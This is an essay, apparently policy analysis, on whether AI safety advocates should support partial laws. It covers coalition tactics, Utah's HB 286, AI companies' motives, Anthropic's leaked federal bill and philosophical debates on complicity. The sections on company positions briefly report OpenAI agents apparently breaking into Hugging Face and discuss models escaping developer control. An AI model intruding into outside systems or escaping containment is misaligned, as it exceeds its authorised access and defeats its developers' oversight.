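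A similar thing happened with climate policy. In 2009 the House passed a bill to limit greenhouse gas emissions. TheClean.org, a coalition of grassroots groups, had opposed it because the public might see it as a win and think the problem was solved. The Senate never voted on the bill, and Congress passed no comparably ambitious climate law until 2022. That law relied mainly on subsidies. The coalition was too small to have caused the 2009 bill's failure, but anyone who expected a stronger bill to follow soon was wrong.

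Interest in AI could also fade, or the new majority could waste its chance by quarrelling over who is in charge. Representative Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next House speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI. By November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own committees' power, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues.

The new Congress and Trump's term both end in January 2029. If Trump blocks a stronger bill, advocates may have to wait two years and then win another election. That wait might be tolerable for someone who expects the most dangerous systems in the 2030s, but not for someone who expects them in 2027.

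The model gives little support to refusing a partial law in the hope that a disaster will persuade legislators to pass a much stronger one. Suppose a disaster moves the deciding legislator's ideal from 6 to 8. Advocates who control the agenda can then win a 10 whether or not a partial law exists, as the first row of the table shows. When advocates control the agenda, refusing the partial law helps them only if the deciding legislator's ideal is between 2.5 and 7. Below that range she won't accept much in any case, and above it she will accept the strictest law even if a partial one already exists. The partial law might also prevent the disaster.

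### Utah's HB 286 and modest demands

People who support partial laws often argue that only modest bills pass. Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former Google employee, introduced HB 286 in Utah in January 2026. The bill is a useful test of that argument because its requirements were about as modest as those of SB 53.

The bill used much the same thresholds as SB 53 and, like it, would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents within 15 days. Developers would also have needed a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that children were likely to access. Employees could have sued if the company punished them for reporting problems. The bill would not have banned any models or required audits.

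The bill seemed to have good prospects. Its sponsor belonged to the party that controlled the legislature, and a committee approved a revised version 8–0, according to the Utah House of Representatives (2026). On 12 February, the White House sent its letter opposing the bill to the state Senate majority leader. Fiefia said the message was one line long and didn't explain what was wrong with the bill, according to NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026).

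Accounts differ on how the bill failed. Broadband Breakfast reported that it died in the state Senate, but BillTrack50 (2026) records that the House filed it among its bills not passed on 6 March, so it apparently never reached the Senate. Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it. The White House letter may not have been the only cause. The House had postponed the bill on 5 February, a week before the letter, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). Fiefia also said he had been hearing concerns from the administration before the letter.

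Utah's HB 286 failed even though its demands were modest. Illinois adopted a stricter law with independent audits in the same year, so the strength of the opposition mattered more in these two states than the strictness of the bill. Modesty may still have helped HB 286, since a stricter bill might not have got through committee. But weakening a bill helps only if it wins over someone who could block it. If the White House objected to any state regulation of frontier developers, no amendment would have satisfied it.

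Before giving up part of a bill, then, advocates should ask the people who could block it which changes would alter their position. If no change would, advocates lose little by keeping the stronger text and trying again later. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in 2027, this time as a state senator. He won his seat by beating a sitting Republican senator in the June primary, with 69.5 per cent of the vote. Voters may have chosen him for other reasons, but opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't stop him from winning.

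### How a partial law can split a coalition

A strong AI law usually needs support from groups that want different things. Some care most about catastrophic risk, and others about children, jobs or privacy. If a partial law gives one group what it wants, that group has less reason to help the others.

Suppose a fuller law needs 51 votes in a legislature of 100. Child-safety groups can persuade 30 members, and groups worried about catastrophe can persuade another 25, for a total of 55. If the legislature first passes a law on children's use of chatbots and five of the 30 lose interest, the fuller law has only 50 votes and fails.

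Lawyers in the American civil rights movement faced this problem in the 1950s and 1960s. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) wanted to end school segregation, but some Black parents might have settled for better segregated schools. Derrick Bell, an NAACP lawyer, advised a Mississippi community where the authorities had closed the segregated school. As Buisseret and Bernhardt recount, he told residents that the NAACP would help them sue for full desegregation, but not if they only wanted to reopen the school. They filed one of the first desegregation suits in the state. The NAACP kept its campaign together, but local children went without their school in the meantime. In 1976 Bell wrote an influential article about this conflict between the movement's aims and its clients' interests.

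The federal AI bills divided people who might otherwise have worked together. Two Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam and Scott Peters, supported the June draft, while the Democratic leaders of a House commission on AI rejected it as a basis for talks. Among advocates, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said he appreciated the attempt but wanted states to keep leading, according to the Washington Examiner, while the Tech Oversight Project opposed the draft outright.

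The July bill then won over some critics, including Public Knowledge, by leaving states more of their powers. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected, but with fewer allies. The sponsors may not have been trying to divide the critics, since legislators also improve bills by fixing what critics complain about.

Even Fiefia might accept such a division. Keith reports that Fiefia said at a panel in December that states should keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud while the federal government dealt with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The July bill would have divided the work similarly, although Fiefia opposed broad preemption.

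### Conditional support

A coalition can try to stay together by agreeing on its conditions before negotiations begin. Each member names the change it needs most, and all promise not to endorse the bill until it includes those changes. The sponsors then can't win over one group with a small concession and ignore the rest. They also learn what would earn the whole coalition's support, which gives them a reason to keep negotiating.

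Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions, said of the June draft that the federation "would applaud any serious effort to regulate potentially dangerous AI technologies" but would not accept a bill that tied states' hands, according to MeriTalk. The sponsors could see from this what they had to remove. The condition also helped the unions' allies, because it protected state AI laws in general, not just those about work.

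Sponsors have to believe that a group will withhold its endorsement if they reject its conditions and give it if they meet them. If the group has often endorsed bills that ignored its demands, sponsors will expect it to do so again. If it responds to every concession with a new demand, they will stop making concessions. A group can avoid both problems by publishing the wording it wants and endorsing the bill promptly if the sponsors adopt it.

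The conditions can also be too weak. Mowshowitz criticised Anthropic's draft partly because legislators would treat it as the most the company was asking for, so any compromise would be weaker. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. He also said some members of Congress had deep reservations about passing any bill that didn't limit regulation at the state or federal level. If a bill can't pass without those members, demanding no preemption amounts to opposing the bill, and the coalition should decide whether it means to do that.

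Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether legislators are themselves holding out for a better law. In September 2026, bipartisan talks in the Senate were the most likely route to an AI safety law that year. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators disagreed about how far the bill should go, and that Maria Cantwell, the lead Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had made her concerns public. She might have been setting conditions, waiting for the election or simply objecting to the text.

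Members of a coalition also need to agree on when their promise ends. Without an end date, a group that could have won real protection for children may wait for years because its allies' demands have no chance of passing. But if opponents learn the date, they can refuse to negotiate until then and afterward make each group a separate offer. The coalition could instead agree to review its conditions after an event that would show whether the fuller law still had a chance, such as a presidential veto.

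## Why do AI companies back partial rules, and how should their support be read?

An AI company's support for a bill that would regulate it does not show that the bill is sensible, as some people assume, or toothless, as others do. The company may fear what its models could do, want its rivals to follow the same rules, or hope to avoid something stricter, and any of these motives could lead it to endorse the same bill. Advocates will usually learn more by reading the bill and considering what would happen without it.

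### What a company can gain from a partial law

Some executives may believe that their technology is dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had tried to put "prudence over profit" and had called for regulation even when critics accused it of regulatory capture, which means getting rules written in its own favour. An executive who believes this should back rules that cost the company money, ask for stricter ones as the danger grows, and object when legislators weaken a bill.

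A company that pays for precautions is also at a disadvantage if its competitors skip them. A law that binds everyone removes that disadvantage, so a company might want one even if it cared little about safety. It would then support duties that it already meets and its rivals don't.

Hot Air's opinion column *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) gives a harsher version of this theory, claiming that Anthropic wants evaluators with ties to the company to control the whole industry. Amodei's latest proposals don't fit this well, because government agencies or government-licensed testers would carry out the mandatory tests. Anthropic also doesn't seem to be trying to burden small competitors. Its June 2026 framework would cover only companies that develop very large models and have annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic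 Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The rules would still bind its main rivals, such as OpenAI and Google.

Other companies mainly want to know which rules apply to them. In December 2026, Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, complained about laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do so. Keith reports him saying that the real question was whether the country had a consistent approach, and that preemption was not an aim in itself. A company with this motive might accept fairly strict duties in return for a limit on how strict state laws can be.

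Anthropic has reasons to want predictable rules. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Anthropic's executives may therefore fear a broad federal power to stop models, even if they think the government sometimes needs to stop one.

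Supporting regulation can also improve a company's reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says those companies nearly always became more interested in the practices. That may make the whole industry safer. But a company that wanted only the reputation would publicly praise a bill while privately lobbying against its costly provisions.

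Finally, a company may support a weak law to prevent a strong one. A company with this motive would likely start supporting a bill when a stricter law begins to look likely, and would choose a bill that limits what legislators can do later. Buisseret and Bernhardt found this incentive for opponents of reform who expect to lose an election.

A company can have several of these motives at once. Before its shares began trading in November 2026, Anthropic repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. Kevin Frazier, writing in Lawfare in January 2026, advised policymakers to listen to Amodei but to remember his financial stake.

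### AI Now's warning and Washington's facial recognition law

In June 2025, Amodei argued in the New York Times against the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. He suggested a federal transparency standard instead, which could then replace state rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, replied that weak regulation could be as harmful as none.

Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, agreed with Amodei that AI companies should have to disclose more. But they feared a federal law that would require basic disclosures and stop states from requiring anything stricter. Such a law could make the industry look properly regulated without changing its practices. They wanted bans on the worst uses of AI, tests before release, limits on the use of personal data, and stronger competition law.

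Their argument is strongest against a law with ceiling preemption, which bars states from setting stricter rules, and weaker against a law that leaves states free to act. Anthropic backed California's SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure, and Illinois still required audits the following year. A weak law that lets states go further would be as bad as no law only if it reduced demand for stronger rules enough to cancel its own benefits. The experiments on crowding out make that plausible only for laws that do very little.

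Brennan and colleagues' main historical example is facial recognition. In 2019, many campaigners wanted to ban the police from using it. Several technology companies that had resisted regulation began to say they supported it, but the measures they backed would have undercut a ban. Washington State passed one such law in March 2020 with Microsoft's support. Its sponsor, state senator Joe Nguyen, worked for Microsoft at the time. The American Civil Liberties Union of Washington had wanted a moratorium instead.

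AI Now's description of the law as "optional audits and stakeholder engagement" is only partly right. Companies that sell facial recognition to public agencies must let outsiders test it for accuracy and bias, but nobody has to run the tests. An agency must publish a report on how it will use the technology and hold at least three public meetings, but it can go ahead even if the public objects. But the law also generally requires police to get a warrant before using facial recognition to track someone or identify people in real time, and a human must review decisions that have serious effects on someone. Police can still compare a suspect's photograph with a database without a warrant.

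The law took effect in July 2021, and the state did not later ban police use. But the law left local governments free to go further. In June 2021, King County, which includes Seattle, banned its own agencies, including the sheriff's office, from using facial recognition. Voters in Bellingham approved a similar ban that November.

So the weak law may have made a statewide ban less likely, as AI Now's argument implies, but it didn't end the campaign for bans. If the law had overridden local rules, neither of these local bans would have been possible. Microsoft's motives are also hard to know. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, the company said it would not sell facial recognition to American police until Congress passed a law on the technology. That decision cost Microsoft some sales but protected its reputation.

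### What Anthropic and OpenAI have said about AI bills

Anthropic has generally supported state laws on frontier AI, sometimes after getting them changed. In July 2024 it asked California legislators to narrow SB 1047, in particular by dropping penalties for careless practices that had not yet caused harm. They made many of the changes it wanted. Amodei then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that Anthropic was not certain.

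Anthropic was less hesitant about later bills. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recounts its support for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. By June 2026 the company was calling for "more serious and binding regulation", according to Quartz (2026). A company worried about its own technology would ask for stricter rules as AI improved, as Anthropic did. But Anthropic could also have wanted to bind its rivals, since it already did most of what SB 53 required.

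OpenAI's position has changed more. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that regulation was essential. Fifteen months later, as Brennan and colleagues point out, the company was lobbying against SB 1047, arguing that Congress, not the states, should regulate frontier AI. But in 2025 it proposed that any federal requirements be voluntary, and asked Newsom to let companies satisfy California's rules by following federal or European arrangements.

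In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework, in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders and the draft Great American AI Act appeared, according to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September.

That call came about seven weeks after OpenAI found that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face. The discovery may have convinced its executives that voluntary rules were not enough. But it also embarrassed the company and made a law more likely, so executives who only wanted to protect OpenAI's reputation or influence that law might have made the same announcement.

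The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is even weaker evidence of what each company wants from Congress. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court. A company could sign it either as a first step towards binding rules or as a substitute for them. In Malhotra and colleagues' experiments, voluntary programmes reduced support for regulation most when every company joined.

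Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that even one company abandoning its voluntary commitments could put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Companies can also keep such commitments only in part. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but Mowshowitz says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has fully done so, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

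### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. It would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers, report major incidents to the Commerce Department, and hire independent evaluators registered with the department. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

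The government could stop a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of a disaster on the scale that SB 53 covers, with over 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to suspend the model, and no other federal agency or official could suspend it.

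In return, the bill would override state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. It would leave state laws on child safety and civil rights alone, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, thought the federal bill would leave people less protected from catastrophe than existing law does. He read one clause as stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a dangerous model, which would leave that power to the federal government alone. The power would be very hard to use. The Commerce Department would have to show a judge that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would give the department's opinion no special weight. The judge would also have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer,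 but Calvin pointed out that the bill did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, added that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would also override state laws, only Congress could make the rules stricter. Hashim did credit the draft with better provisions on companies' security than the FRONTIER Act, and with addressing both models that escape containment and the automation of AI research.

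Mowshowitz also objected to the timing. He thought the draft showed that Anthropic was more afraid of the government enforcing rules against it than of the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone.

Bullock's view was more mixed. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said Anthropic had gone further than other frontier developers by proposing it. He liked that evaluators would work with a company continuously and have better access to information than under the FRONTIER Act. But he thought the draft was weaker than that bill because it had weaker emergency powers and gave the government almost no power to write further rules. He added that someone who took safety seriously might still want to limit these powers if they expected a president to abuse them. He was more critical of the lack of licensing, which would let evaluators compete by being lenient.

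The draft was also at odds with what Anthropic was telling California. In a letter to Newsom dated 15 October, the day before the leak, the company said the government should be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. If Calvin read the draft correctly, it would have prevented California from adopting this proposal. In the same letter, Anthropic opposed requiring developers to build a "kill switch" for a whole model and preferred narrower measures, such as disabling a single agent or cutting off one customer.

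Anthony Cimino replied for Anthropic within days, saying the company would rewrite the preemption clause to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. He said Anthropic would also reconsider the risk thresholds, which it had copied from California law, and look for ways to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient evaluator. He defended a meaningful role for the courts in suspending models but agreed that the standard of proof must not be so high that the government could never use the power.

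Cimino compared this power to existing emergency powers over workplace safety. Mowshowitz answered that the Labor Secretary can get a temporary court order in a workplace emergency without first warning the employer, so the comparison supports a stronger power than the draft's. He also argued that a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo.

Mowshowitz and Cimino also disagreed about whether Anthropic had learned from the summer's incidents. Mowshowitz said an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion would fall below the draft's thresholds. Cimino said developers would have to report any model that broke containment and gained access to outside systems. If Cimino is right, OpenAI would have had to report the intrusion, although the government might still have been unable to stop the models involved.

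### How Anthropic's position changed in November

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a revised bill, but Amodei outlined a different position on 30 November. He wrote that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. The table compares his outline with the earlier proposals.

| | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October | Amodei's outline, November |
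|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the largest developers | Licensed auditors | Registered evaluators without a licence | Government agencies or licensed testers, plus evaluators working inside companies |
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The government, under set conditions |
| Stricter state rules on disclosure, audits and incidents | Barred | Barred | Allowed "in most areas" |

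Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to help build its successors. He still opposed a pause in AI development. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said that slowing down was not enough and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

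The critics may have persuaded Amodei, but his essay also appeared after the Democrats had won Congress and Trahan had published her version of the FRONTIER Act, which included a floor. By then, a company that wanted to influence the next bill had good reason to stop asking for a ceiling. His phrase "in most areas" also does not specify which state rules he would still override.

### What a company's support is evidence of

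An endorsement is evidence that a bill is good only if the company is more likely to endorse good bills than bad ones. Suppose half of all AI bills would improve on the status quo, and a company endorses 60 per cent of those and 50 per cent of the rest. Its endorsement raises the chance that a bill is an improvement from 50 to about 55 per cent, and its refusal to endorse lowers the chance to about 44 per cent. These numbers are invented, but someone who thinks a company's motives are badly mixed should expect an effect of roughly this size.

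Anthropic's record shows why reading a proposal's text is more useful than judging it by the company behind it. Anthropic supported SB 53, which left the state legislature free to add stricter rules, but it also wrote a federal draft that would have overridden most of SB 53. A reader who relied on their opinion of Anthropic would have treated the two alike, despite their very different effects on existing law.

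Industry opposition is no more reliable a guide to a bill's strength than industry support. Trade associations objected to SB 53 even though it mostly required disclosure.

An endorsement is better evidence that the company finds the bill acceptable, so a supporter estimating *b* should check whether the company already does what the bill requires. If it does, most of the benefit must come from changing other companies' behaviour or preventing this one from becoming less careful. The endorsement may also make the bill more likely to pass, because legislators worried about its cost can point to a company that accepts it.

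The October draft fits particularly well with the idea that Anthropic feared arbitrary government orders, because a company with that fear would want a judge to approve any suspension and would want other agencies kept out. The preemption clause could reflect a wish for legal certainty, a wish to forestall stronger state laws, or both. But a company that wanted only to forestall regulation would have had little reason to let a court halt its internal use of a model, a provision that even Mowshowitz called a big improvement. Anthropic probably wanted both some binding rules and limits on what governments could do to it.

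### How a company could make its support credible

A company can show that it wants a fuller law by taking steps that a less sincere company would be reluctant to take. The simplest step is to endorse a stricter bill than its own. Anthropic, for example, could back Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and publicly ask for amendments that would raise its costs. Bullock expects members of Congress to introduce stronger bills on independent evaluators in the coming months, and Anthropic's response to those will be more informative than its response to a modest one.

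The company could also publish its draft bills and the amendments it asks legislators for. Anthropic's October draft became public only because someone leaked it. If a trade association lobbies against a bill that a member company supports, the company could publicly contradict the association or stop paying for the campaign.

Publishing conditions in advance also helps, as long as the company applies them to itself. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Congress should override state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as the one proposed in Anthropic's own framework. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, argued that the October draft failed this test because it was weaker than the framework and, in places, weaker than existing state laws, for example on how quickly companies must report incidents. Anthropic could avoid this criticism by showing, clause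 by clause, how its next draft compares with the framework and with state laws.

A company can also follow a rule before it becomes law. According to InfoCom, Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and it plans to try waiting 14 days before using a new model in research to improve later ones. The delay will probably cost it money, so it is better evidence of concern than an essay. Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days. He can be sincere about this even though Anthropic plans to wait only 14, because a company that waited three months alone could fall behind its rivals. That risk is one reason to want a law. Anthropic could promise to wait 60 days if its main competitors did the same.

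A company can also show that it means what it says by making its promises enforceable under existing laws. Mowshowitz says Anthropic wrote a safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its own safety policy separate. If Anthropic put its strictest promises in the SB 53 framework, the state could penalise it for breaking them.

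## Is it wrong to support a law that leaves serious harms lawful?

Supporters of a law can face a moral complaint even if the law reduces harm overall. Suppose a safety group endorses a bill that makes AI developers publish plans for preventing catastrophes but does nothing about chatbots that encourage people to harm themselves. The mother of a teenager who died after talking to such a chatbot might ask why the group supported a law that still allows them. The group can reply that the law will probably save lives, but that doesn't address her question about the group's own involvement.

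The general objection is that anyone who votes for or endorses a law shares responsibility for what it permits. The two-period calculation doesn't resolve this objection, because it only adds up good and harm, and many people think some acts are wrong even when they reduce the total harm. The theologian Angel Rodríguez Luño, in *The Catholic Lawmaker and the Problem of a Seriously Unjust Law* (2002), holds that nobody may obey an order to kill ten innocent people, even to prevent the killing of thirty. If voting for a law that permits a grave wrong is the same kind of act, the law's good results don't justify the vote.

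### Section 73 of Evangelium Vitae

Catholic writers on abortion have debated this problem more fully than anyone else. They hold that abortion kills someone with a right to life, but Catholic legislators can often limit it without being able to ban it. Readers who reject that premise can follow the argument by substituting a practice they consider gravely wrong.

In *Evangelium Vitae*, a papal letter on threats to human life, John Paul II (1995) repeated that nobody may vote for a law that permits abortion. But in section 73 he considered a legislator whose vote will decide whether a more restrictive law replaces a more permissive one. He concluded that she may support the restrictive law to limit the harm if full repeal is impossible and everyone knows that she opposes abortion absolutely.

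Rodríguez Luño reads this permission narrowly. He thinks a legislator must abstain if the permissive law will fail without her vote, and should vote against both proposals if it is certain to pass anyway.

Italian voters had faced a similar choice in 1981. Campaigners against abortion drafted two proposals to cut back the existing law, and the Constitutional Court allowed only the weaker one onto the ballot. Senator Raniero La Valle, who wanted to keep the existing law, said that Catholics would in effect be voting for "Catholic abortion". A Jesuit journal, *La Civiltà Cattolica*, replied that the campaigners were repealing as much of the law as they could. They could prove that they wanted more, because they had already proposed it. Voters rejected the weaker proposal. A Californian group that had campaigned for SB 1047 before endorsing SB 53 could likewise point to its earlier campaign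 as proof that it wanted a stronger law.

The legal philosopher John Finnis developed the best-known defence of such votes. In *Unjust Laws in a Democratic Society*, Finnis (1996) imagines a bill that makes abortion lawful up to 16 weeks. The bill would permit some abortions in a country that bans them all, but in a country that already allows abortion up to 24 weeks, it would prohibit abortion between 16 and 24 weeks. A legislator in the second country can support the bill purely as a prohibition, although its text mentions only what is lawful.

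Finnis thinks the legislator must also consider the side effects of her vote. Catholic moralists distinguish formal cooperation in a wrong, where a person intends the wrong, from material cooperation, where she contributes to it without intending it. They say formal cooperation is never allowed, but material cooperation can sometimes be justified. A legislator who votes for the bill cooperates materially in continuing the permission up to 16 weeks, and her vote may also mislead people into thinking she approves of it. Finnis thinks she can accept these side effects only if she has done what she reasonably can to avoid them. That means trying to persuade the legislature to protect everyone, saying publicly what remains wrong, and explaining that she isn't trading some lives for others.

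Finnis compares the bill with the law already in force. Comparing it with the law people expect next can give a different answer. Rodríguez Luño considers a country where abortion is illegal but parliament will almost certainly soon pass a very permissive law. He thinks it would be wrong for opponents of abortion to propose a narrower permission to prevent this, because they would be responsible for a new wrong. In his view, they may try to improve a bill that others propose, but must vote against it at the end.

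Someone who judges laws by their results would disagree, since the narrower permission would save more lives than the law that is coming. The same dispute could arise over AI if a legislator proposed a modest limit on state AI laws because she expected a later Congress to bar them altogether. By Rodríguez Luño's reasoning, she would be responsible for every important protection her bill removed, even if her forecast was right.

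### Harte and the people a law leaves out

Colin Harte, a British activist against abortion and for disabled people's rights, thinks Finnis and others allow too much. In his book *Changing Unjust Laws Justly*, he objects to bills that ban most abortions but make exceptions for disabled children or for those conceived through rape. He once accepted such compromises, according to the National Catholic Register's review *Defend Life in All its Conditions*, but changed his mind partly because of Alison Davis, a fellow campaigner born with a disability that many people consider a reason for abortion.

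Harte argues that these exceptions abandon the people who already have the least protection. He thinks legislators should support only laws that treat all the unborn equally, even if more abortions result. He also reads section 73 as covering only restrictive proposals that are themselves just, according to the bookseller Woodslane's description of the book. He considers a bill that singles out disabled children for exclusion unjust, even if the legislator has good intentions.

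Finnis and Harte therefore disagree about what a legislator does when she votes. Finnis thinks she chooses a change in the law, so the meaning of her vote depends on what the law was before. Harte thinks she is also responsible for which practices the new law prohibits and which it leaves lawful, because she helps to enact that particular law.

The philosopher Helen Watt takes a position between them. In *Improving Unjust Laws Without Inviting Unjust Plans* (2020), she points out that every law addresses some wrongs and leaves others for later. Even a complete ban on abortion might not protect embryos in fertility clinics. She compares supporting such a law to defending one political prisoner, which doesn't mean the lawyer intends the execution of the prisoners she can't defend. Watt follows Finnis in distinguishing a law that makes a practice permitted from one that merely leaves it permitted.

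But Watt agrees with Harte that the choice of exceptions can do harm. A bill that banned abortion except for one severe condition would send the public the message that children with that condition matter less. A bill that banned only abortions for Down's syndrome would protect fewer children, but she thinks it might send a less harmful message, because its supporters could say they opposed all other abortions too. A law that names the people it protects may therefore be better in this respect than a broader one whose exceptions single out a group.

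Watt also rejects some laws that Finnis's argument might seem to allow. She accepts selective bans but opposes laws that instruct people how to commit or prepare for a wrong. In *Cooperation and Immoral Laws* (2012), she applies this to agencies that license research on embryos. Fewer embryos might be destroyed under a strict agency than with no rules, but the agency would invite scientists to apply for permission to do something she considers wrong. She thinks inviting them to apply would be wrong even if the officials never meant to grant a licence.

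This last argument doesn't affect most people in AI safety, because they think it is acceptable for companies to develop advanced AI if they take enough care, and Watt doesn't object to regulating a permissible activity. It is a problem for people who think building superintelligent AI is wrong in itself. On Watt's reasoning, they could support a ban on the largest training runs but not a system in which officials approved those runs one at a time. Many of them would find this too strict, since a regulator that refused nearly every application would come close to the ban they wanted.

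### Complicity as a matter of degree

Some secular philosophers treat complicity as a matter of degree. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that contributing to a wrong can be bad in itself and still be the right thing to do, if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. One of their cases is aid to Rwandan refugees after the 1994 genocide. Food and medicine kept the refugees alive but also helped the killers who controlled many of the camps.

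Lepora and Goodin think a person is complicit if she knowingly contributes to a wrong, even if she doesn't share the wrongdoer's aims. According to the summary in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, how much blame she deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible she is for her own act, how much she contributes and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Her contribution counts for more if the wrong couldn't have happened without it, if it came close to the harm in the chain of events, or if nobody can reverse it. Someone who makes the plan is usually more to blame than someone who goes along with it.

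These factors separate people whom the simple objection treats alike. A group that endorses SB 53 contributes almost nothing to the harms the law doesn't cover, since those harms would have been lawful without it. A lobbyist who writes a clause barring states from acting against those harms contributes a great deal, especially if the bill has no sunset clause. A legislator who accepts the lobbyist's clause to save the rest of the bill contributes more than the group but less than the lobbyist.

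If a justified compromise remains partly wrong, its supporters also have a reason to go back and help the people it left out, rather than sign it and move on. An excuse is not enough for someone still deciding whether to support the compromise. *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, a review of a book by the philosopher Gregory Mellema, points out that such people want to know whether an act would be justified, not whether others would forgive it.

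When people weigh complicity against results, almost any compromise can look acceptable if they expect enough good from it. Avishai Margalit tried to set a limit in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010). He calls an agreement rotten if it establishes or maintains an inhuman regime, one of cruelty and humiliation that doesn't treat people as human beings. He thinks nobody should make such an agreement, even for peace. He is sympathetic to compromises short of that limit.

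One of Margalit's examples is the bargain over slavery in the US Constitution of 1787. It barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and it required free states to return people who had escaped. Congress banned the import trade from the first day it could, but the duty to return people had no end date. Defenders of the bargain say that the southern states would otherwise have left and kept slavery anyway. Even if that is true, the free states agreed to help enforce slavery, not just to tolerate it elsewhere, and the enslaved people had no say in the bargain.

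Hardly any AI bill comes near Margalit's limit. A law that let companies publish weak safety plans would be inadequate, but it wouldn't maintain a regime of cruelty. A bill might cross that limit if it secured better safety tests for the public by giving legal protection to a government that used AI to persecute a minority. Advocates who call every weak bill a betrayal make real betrayals harder to recognise.

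### Reform as a step towards justice

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls wrote that reforms in an unjust society should be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to move it towards justice. The philosopher A. John Simmons developed this test in a 2010 article, "Ideal and Nonideal Theory". He argued that a reform that makes society more just today can still be a mistake if it makes full justice harder to reach later.

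Simmons's point about later effects resembles asking whether *p1* is lower than *p0* in the two-period calculation, but his test also rules out impermissible steps, however well they would work. Under that test, a reformer couldn't justify a law that sacrificed a few people by showing that it would lead to a better law for everyone else.

The test is hard to apply when people disagree about the ideal. Some advocates want safe development of powerful AI, and others want an international ban on it. A licensing system might bring the first goal closer without leading to the second. Jacob Barrett's *Social Reform in a Complex World* (2020) describes a simpler approach, in which reformers identify particular injustices and propose a narrow remedy for each. This requires less agreement about the ideal, but reformers can miss how one remedy affects the next.

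The legal scholar Gary Francione and the political theorist Robert Garner have had much the same argument about animals. In their book *The Animal Rights Debate* (2010), Francione argues that people should stop using animals altogether. He opposes campaigns for more humane treatment because they make customers more comfortable about eating meat and eggs. An animal charity that praises a farm's better cages, for example, gives the farm something to advertise. He also thinks many welfare laws require little more than what an efficient farmer would do anyway.

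Garner replies that animals are suffering now, and that this matters even if abolition is far away. He sees no good evidence that welfare laws delay stronger protection. In *A Theory of Justice for Animals* (2013), he uses the test that Rawls and Simmons proposed and argues that campaigners should try to end the suffering people inflict on animals, because the public is much more likely to accept this than an end to all use of animals.

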